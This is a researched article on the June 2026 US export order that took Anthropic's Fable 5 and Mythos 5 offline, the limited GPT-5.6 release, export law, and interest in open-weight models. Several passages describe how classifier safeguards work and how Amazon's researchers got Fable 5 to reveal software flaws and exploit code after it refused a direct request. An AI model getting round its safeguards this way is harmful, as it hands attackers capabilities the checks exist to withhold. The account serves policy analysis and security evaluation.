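# US restrictions on top Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026 and the interest in open-source AI

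## Open and closed models, and how things stood before June 2026

In June 2026 the United States government restricted access to the strongest AI models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, after the government ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to companies that the government had approved. On July 9 the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported that these moves had "sparked growing interest in open-source models", especially Chinese ones. The press usually uses "open-source" to mean models that anyone can download and run. Hürriyet Daily News in Turkey published the story as *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (2026), and Digital Journal's copy (2026) carries AFP's byline.

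AFP's story left out that both restrictions were over. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, Fable 5 came back on July 1, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, the day the story ran. AFP also wrote that the order to Anthropic came "in early June", but it came on June 12. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 was on limited release for 13.

Interest in open models does not show that companies used them, though AFP's headline described a "surge". PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026), published the next day and crediting AFP, described a "shift". AFP's evidence was mostly interviews. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, described the loss of Fable 5 as a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative, but AFP does not report that he moved any work to one. Oren Michels,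 chief executive of Barndoor AI, said that no large company now buys from a single AI supplier, but a company could also achieve this by paying both Anthropic and OpenAI. The story's one usage figure compares only January and June, so it cannot show whether the change came before or after June 12. AFP also mentioned two other causes, the rising cost of closed models and the release of a strong Chinese model, GLM-5.2, at about the same time. There was some interest in open models, but it is much harder to say how much of it the restrictions caused.

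Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and two Axios reports, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported the partial clearance of June 26.

- **May 13, 2025:** The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the AI diffusion rule, which would have put export controls on some AI models.
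- **March 4, 2026:** The Department of War notifies Anthropic that it is a "supply chain risk".
- **April 7:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives it only to selected partners.
- **June 2:** President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government review of new models.
- **June 9:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners.
- **June 12:** The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone.
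- **June 26:** The Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for certain partners. OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies.
- **June 30:** The government lifts the controls on Anthropic's models, and Fable 5 returns the next day.
- **July 9:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public. AFP's story appears.

### Weights, tokens and jailbreaks

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and those of a few cloud partners, which makes these models closed. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* also lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes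 the weights for download.

Customers reach a closed model through an app or through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Model developers charge for API use by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it produced. At those rates, summarizing a 10,000-word document in 1,000 words cost about 20 cents. That is trivial for one document but adds up for a company whose software calls the model many thousands of times a day.

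A model router, such as OpenRouter or Vercel AI Gateway, passes requests to many developers' models through one API. Customers can change models by editing roughly one line of code, so router usage data shows switching early. But these customers have chosen to make switching easy, and a bank with a yearly contract may behave quite differently.

The Anthropic case centred on a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that are probably harmless. In Anthropic's published scheme, a minor jailbreak gets past the block on requests in that margin but reaches nothing harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. These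 safeguards depend on the developer controlling the server, because anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave the classifiers out.

### Four ways to use a model

Public debate about "Chinese AI" often treats four common arrangements as one. People worry about whether someone can take the model away and who can read what users type into it, and the arrangements differ on both.

| Arrangement | Who can cut off access | Who sees the data |
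|---|---|---|
| Closed model from its developer or a cloud partner | The developer, the cloud partner, or a government with power over either | The developer or the cloud partner, depending on the contract |
| Open-weight model on its Chinese developer's servers | The developer, the Chinese government, or the user's own government by blocking the service | The developer, a company under Chinese law |
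| The same model on a US or European host | The host or the host's government, though the user can move to another host | The host, but not the Chinese developer |
| The same model on the user's own machines | Nobody from a distance, though a government could make its use illegal | Only the user |

On June 12 the first arrangement failed customers who had done nothing wrong and had no say. Some of them also had another reason to look elsewhere, because Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A law firm or hospital that cannot let a supplier keep its documents for a month had this problem from June 9, before any government order.

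The second arrangement gives a user little independence, because even if the model is open, the user is still renting it and sending prompts to a company in China. Mengad told AFP that Chinese models posed no risk and that the fears were more psychological than rational. On data, that assessment is fair for a model run on the user's own hardware, but it fits the developer's own app poorly.

AFP's remark that nobody can take an open model back once it is out likewise applies to the files, but a company that rents the model from a host can still lose the service overnight if the host drops it or a government pressures the host. The company can then get the identical model elsewhere, which no customer of Fable 5 could do once Anthropic switched it off everywhere. Using a router adds another firm that may be able to read or stop the traffic.

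The fourth arrangement gives the user the most control but is the most demanding to run. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion weights, which take up about a terabyte of memory at one byte each. That is several times what a single AI chip holds, so running one requires a server with many such chips and people who can maintain it. The model also doesn't change until the user installs a newer one. Smaller open models run on a good desktop computer, but a Fable 5 user would not accept one as a replacement. For most businesses that want a strong open model, a host is the realistic choice.

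### Who releases open models

Strictly speaking, "open-source" requires more than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must also be free to use the system for any purpose. Very few strong models qualify. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, comes close with its OLMo models because it publishes the training data too. Most developers of open-weight models publish a technical report but not the training data, and some attach conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The weights are enough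 to run a model, so the distinction matters little to someone who fears losing access, though it does matter to someone who wants to check what went into the training.

By mid-2026 most of the strongest open-weight models came from China. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, publishes the Qwen family, though it has kept some of its largest models closed. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) makes the GLM models, and MiniMax makes a series under its own name. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), an Associated Press story from late July carried by WTOP News, described these models as making inroads in the United States.

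AFP described France's Mistral as "largely alone" among Western companies in still championing open models. OpenAI also released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, and Google has its Gemma family. But neither company publishes the weights of its best models, so a business that wanted a near-frontier model with downloadable weights had mainly Chinese models to choose from.

Meta used to fill that gap. It released Llama's weights from 2023 on, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that open source was the way forward for AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. By the time of AFP's story, Meta had stepped back from its earlier advocacy of open source. This retreat was unrelated to the June restrictions, but it meant that a customer leaving a closed American model for an open one would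 probably end up with a Chinese one.

### Washington's hands-off policy

Until June 2026 the Trump administration had mostly loosened the rules on American AI developers. The clearest example was its treatment of the AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The law firm Steptoe describes the rule as the first that would have put export controls on model weights. It would also have required a licence to export certain advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, says the controls on weights would have covered only certain advanced closed models.

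On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and promised a replacement, but gave no date. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that thirteen months later Anthropic's new models were still free of export restrictions. The order of June 12 broke sharply with the administration's stance.

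### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's contracts for national security work prohibited using its AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the new term, and that Anthropic refused on February 26.

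The next day Hegseth announced on X that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. President Trump announced the company's removal from all federal systems, and the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI. Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4. No American company had received this designation before, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026). On March 6 the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

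The label's reach was disputed. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers. Anthropic has since estimated the damage at billions of dollars in lost business. If even part of that is right, some customers had a reason to look for alternatives to Claude three months before the June order, and a fall in Anthropic's share of use during the spring may be partly due to the Pentagon's label.

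Hegseth had made two designations under separate laws, and the courts have so far split over them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one.

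The majority in Washington took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. The Pentagon did not want to depend on a model that Anthropic could restrict. Anthropic's foreign customers had much the same fear after June 12, except that they were worried about restrictions by the US government.

### Mythos Preview

During the legal dispute, Anthropic had a model that the government wanted. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, reported that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company wanted to give the industry time to prepare. Anthropic counted roughly 50 initial partners, while Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new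 cyber product* put the number at around 40, at least two of them in the federal government. One user was the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had just labelled Anthropic a risk. The same month, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to defenders it had vetted. Both companies were already choosing, on their own initiative, who could use their most sensitive models.

Anthropic's relations with the White House improved for a while. Amodei met officials there on April 17, and the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). But at the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen Mythos access to 120 companies, according to an AFP story in The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model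 access* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives a lower figure, probably because it counts only the companies being added. The White House said it was concerned about security and a shortage of computing power.

By June, anyone following Anthropic had known for six weeks that the White House wanted a say in who used the company's strongest model. The method, an export order that took effect immediately, does seem to have been a surprise, and AFP later wrote that the June restrictions "blindsided the tech world".

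The objection to wider access did not prevail. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of close work with its partners, the security industry and the US government before the expansion. Trump signed the executive order on AI the same day. It asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government review before release, a request that Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* describes as voluntary. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public, after the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards.

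## The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, which Anthropic released on June 9 in two versions with different safeguards. At the launch, Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model in the world. It offered Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to the Project Glasswing partners who already had Mythos Preview. Everyone else got Fable 5, which uses classifiers to keep users from accessing the model's most dangerous skills.

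The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the other sessions, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

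In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on hacking tests such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 was giving the answers. If the classifiers failed completely, anyone with a paid account would have something close to Mythos 5.

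Deciding what to block is hard because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. In July Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a system as a security test, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better control who has access |
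| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure programming, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The blocked requests in the bottom two rows make up most of the safety margin. A classifier cannot determine a user's intent with certainty, so Anthropic must choose how suspicious a request has to look before it is blocked. A stricter setting annoys more honest users but lets fewer attackers through. It also makes any jailbreak more likely to be minor. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and security professionals joked about how much it blocked on launch day.

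Before the launch, outside testers in a bug bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a short test. Anthropic disclosed this on June 9 and wrote that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could catch the people trying.

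An administration official later complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). That is true, but Anthropic had publicly disclosed the risk. The company also says the government explicitly approved the release.

### From a phone call to an export order

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, which has put at least $13 billion into the company and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed the events from interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials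 that was supposed to be about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because AI-assisted hacking posed a danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that other companies' frontier models also had worrying hacking skills.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It's unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

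The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. People close to Anthropic deny that he refused. An official also told Fox Business that the company had claimed Amodei, its chief executive, was at a wellness retreat (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic said that there was no retreat and that executives were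 in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The two sides may largely be describing the same conversations differently. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same things, and officials seem to have taken this as a refusal. If the deadline really was 90 minutes, though, the offer to let Anthropic fix the problem meant little, because the fix that the government eventually accepted took more than two weeks.

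Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence to export either model to any country or to transfer it to a foreign national in the United States, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department was apparently using its power over emerging technologies under a 2018 export law for the first time. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

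Fable 5 had been on sale for three and a half days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. A business upset about losing it was probably more worried about what might happen to the next model, or to the Claude models it had used for months.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order applied only to foreign nationals, whether they were inside or outside the United States. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", equivalent to sending it abroad. The order therefore covered a French customer in Paris, a French engineer in California and Anthropic's foreign employees.

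Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. It wrote that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address or credit card does not show citizenship. Business accounts are harder still to check, because one account may carry requests from thousands of a company's employees or customers. Anthropic could perhaps have built passport checks in a few weeks, but it had a few hours and faced criminal penalties for mistakes.

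Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued at the time that the complete shutdown was the order's purpose, and that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls as the available tool. Later reporting supports this. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

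Anthropic's other models stayed available. A customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 through the same account or pay OpenAI for GPT-5.5. Both were easier replacements than an open-weight model, so it is less likely that the shutdown pushed many customers to open models simply because they needed something that worked. They would have needed another reason, such as a lower price or a fear that the government would restrict Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 next.

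### What Amazon found

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Amazon's researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 declined a direct request to look for security problems. The researchers then got it to reveal the flaws during ordinary defensive programming, and turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

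Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because people who maintain software need this kind of help. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. Neither her account nor Anthropic's supports a Fox Business report that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the model's full hacking abilities.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the discoveries as a few minor, already known flaws. The company objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It wrote that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical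 facts.

Anthropic acknowledged in its June 30 account that Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a detail the June 12 statement left out. Producing such code is more serious because using a working exploit takes much less skill than writing one.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Several of them found the same flaws as Fable 5, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. For the exploit demonstration, Anthropic listed eight models, and all of them reproduced it:

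- **Anthropic:** Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- **Moonshot AI:** Kimi K2.7

Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the demonstration cannot have required anything close to Mythos-level skill. The Kimi K2.7 result is more awkward for the government because that model's weights were already public, and no order to an American company could have kept them from a Chinese or Russian intelligence agency. The export controls took these abilities away only from Fable 5's customers.

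Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and its account does not give the number of attempts each model needed. But other experts had reached a similar view before the test. More than a hundred security and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban in a letter covered by Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, reported that the signatories named Kimi among the models that could review code in the same way. They described Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

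Anthropic's test is strong evidence that Amazon's technique was not very dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about Fable 5 as a whole, because a different jailbreak might unlock skills that Kimi K2.7 does not have. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Officials had some reason to worry that a worse jailbreak might follow, especially after the institute's progress towards a universal one. They could have made that argument openly, but it would have applied just as well on June 9, when the government let the launch go ahead.

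### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday an Anthropic executive in Seoul was "very confident" that the models would return within days. Fable 5 stayed offline for another 12 days after June 19, the date some websites give for the return of access. Anthropic's posts show that access did not return that day.

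A US official told Axios that Anthropic had arrived hoping to show it had already solved the problem. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, and the National Security Agency found its changes inadequate and asked for more. The national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury joined the technical discussions, and agency heads gradually gave their approval. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's co-founders, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists.

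On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress". According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), these partners were more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. His letter did not mention Fable 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

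The government had cleared the version with fewer safeguards first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. They could check a list of 100 institutions, whereas Fable 5's public release depended on classifiers they did not yet trust. When the controls ended, foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting while Anthropic negotiated wider access for them.

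On June 30 Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", after the Commerce Department reassessed the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded the government. The main change Anthropic has described is a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

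Moussouris was partly right. Anthropic could block the technique, but the new classifier also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging, and Opus 4.8 answers them instead. Fable 5 was therefore slightly worse for programmers when it returned. Most subscribers could also spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and from July 8 they needed extra credits to use it at all. The classifier and the usage limits could both have reduced use of Fable 5 after its return, whatever customers thought of the government.

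CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this about the old safeguards, its request for further fixes is hard to explain. It may have considered them strong overall but still wanted Anthropic to close this particular gap.

Amazon supported the return. Amy Herzog, security chief of its cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had helped improve the safeguards. Herzog believed the model now offered much stronger reasoning without giving attackers significant new abilities.

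Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before release. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly and share its fixes. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Some of this continued existing work, since Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years.

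Anthropic had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. A private funding round in May had valued the company at $965 billion, and it had since filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility or the risk of another shutdown could obstruct the sale.

### A scale for jailbreaks

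Part of the trouble in June was the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor, while officials called it a threat to national security. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

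Four scores determine the level:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Assessors add the scores and can then raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

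Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Amazon's technique would probably score high for ease and discoverability, since it needed no clever prompting. But if Anthropic's test with the weaker models is right, the capability gain was zero or near zero, and the finding as a whole would score at or near the bottom of the scale. A government using this scale would have had little reason to shut down Fable 5.

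Anthropic's scale rests on a reasonable idea, although it is easy to suspect the company of designing it to vindicate itself. A jailbreak matters because of what it adds to an attacker's abilities, so its score depends on which other models people can get. If Moonshot AI releases a stronger open-weight model, the same jailbreak of a closed model becomes less serious on the scale, even though the closed model has not changed and attackers in general have become more capable. The scale might therefore not reassure an official who wants to limit the overall hacking ability available to attackers.

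### Security worry or political pressure

The government based the order on what Mythos could do. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Another early explanation, which an official gave in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), was that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems, possibly within a few weeks.

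Anthropic had publicly said that Mythos was dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) includes among the first reactions an X post by the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition", a government will eventually believe it. The criticism is fair, although Anthropic's warnings were about the unprotected model, and the company had spent months building safeguards for the public one.

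The White House was also concerned about China because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a single unnamed source cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It was unclear which group this was or why the White House suspected it. Anthropic responded that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

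A better documented dispute concerned a telecommunications company's access to Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to the model, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then disclosed about 50 more, according to a Washington Post story summarised by Herrera and Nolan. One was the telecommunications company, a South Korean firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. The White House says it threatened export controls at that point, while a source close to Anthropic says the company cut off the firm without any threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo noted that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. If the story is accurate, Amazon's warning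 gave part of the government an opportunity to do something it already wanted to do.

The other explanation is that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. It had already fought Anthropic over the Pentagon contract, and Sacks had accused the company of being "woke" and of exaggerating AI's dangers to get favourable regulation. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish" either way.

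Some officials' comments make the personal explanation more plausible. They complained to Axios that Anthropic had "screwed" the people who wanted to give it another chance. They also resented its choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, if perfect protection against jailbreaks proved impossible, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A change of attitude would not be a sensible remedy for an urgent threat from foreign military intelligence.

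Sacks and a White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and some evidence supports them. The White House had led efforts to repair relations in the spring. The warning came from an investor that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and the government withdrew the controls within three weeks, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to destroy the company. The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later also suggests that officials were worried about more than Anthropic.

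Security fears and distrust of Anthropic probably both contributed to the order. Officials were really afraid of Mythos-level hacking, and the jailbreak frightened people who could not easily judge how serious it was. They had also stopped trusting the company, so they didn't believe Amodei when he told them the problem was minor. A company on better terms with the White House might have got a few days to explain itself. Security fears alone cannot explain why the government approved Fable 5's release and then demanded its removal within 90 minutes, over abilities that customers could get from Haiku 4.5.

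Customers' best response depended on the motive for the order. If the order was meant to punish Anthropic, a company could protect itself by moving to OpenAI or Google. If it was the start of a general policy on powerful models, any closed American model could be restricted in the same way, and an open-weight model offered protection that another American supplier could not. On June 12, customers had little way of knowing which it was.

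## Why export law could reach a hosted model but not a downloaded one

Whether the government could treat other models as it had treated Fable 5 depended partly on export law. Lutnick's order worked in practice because Anthropic is an American company and ran the model on servers it controlled, but the order's legal basis was much weaker.

### Licences, deemed exports and is-informed letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian products that could also serve military or intelligence purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses this power through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Most items subject to the regulations can leave the country without a licence. Whether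 an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

The deemed-export rule extended Lutnick's order to foreigners inside the United States. The rule applies to releases of technology or source code, as defined in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*. Such a release counts as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa in Texas studies the design of a controlled chip, the employer needs the same licence it would need to send the design to China. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, so the June 12 order did not cover a French engineer in California with a green card.

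The deemed-export rule can apply to companies that have no foreign customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a foreign employee or contractor might unknowingly use a restricted model through an internal tool that passes requests to it. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the White House, told Schneider in *Emergency Pod* (2026) that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technologies from the rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

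BIS usually changes licence requirements by publishing a rule, but it can also send an is-informed letter privately telling one company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker NVIDIA as recently as 2025 over sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Earlier letters about chips concerned specific trading partners, and public restrictions often followed, as Just Security explained. The letter to Anthropic took the same form but covered all foreign nationals worldwide.

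The licence requirement amounted to a ban, although Anthropic could in theory have applied for permission. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick demanded an "individually-validated license", which means officials would have had to approve each application. Under one of the two rules he cited, BIS starts by presuming it will refuse. No company could run a service for hundreds of millions of people on those terms.

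On June 26 Lutnick dropped the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, "including deemed exports and reexports", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so the organisations' foreign employees could use the model. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

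### The powers that Lutnick cited

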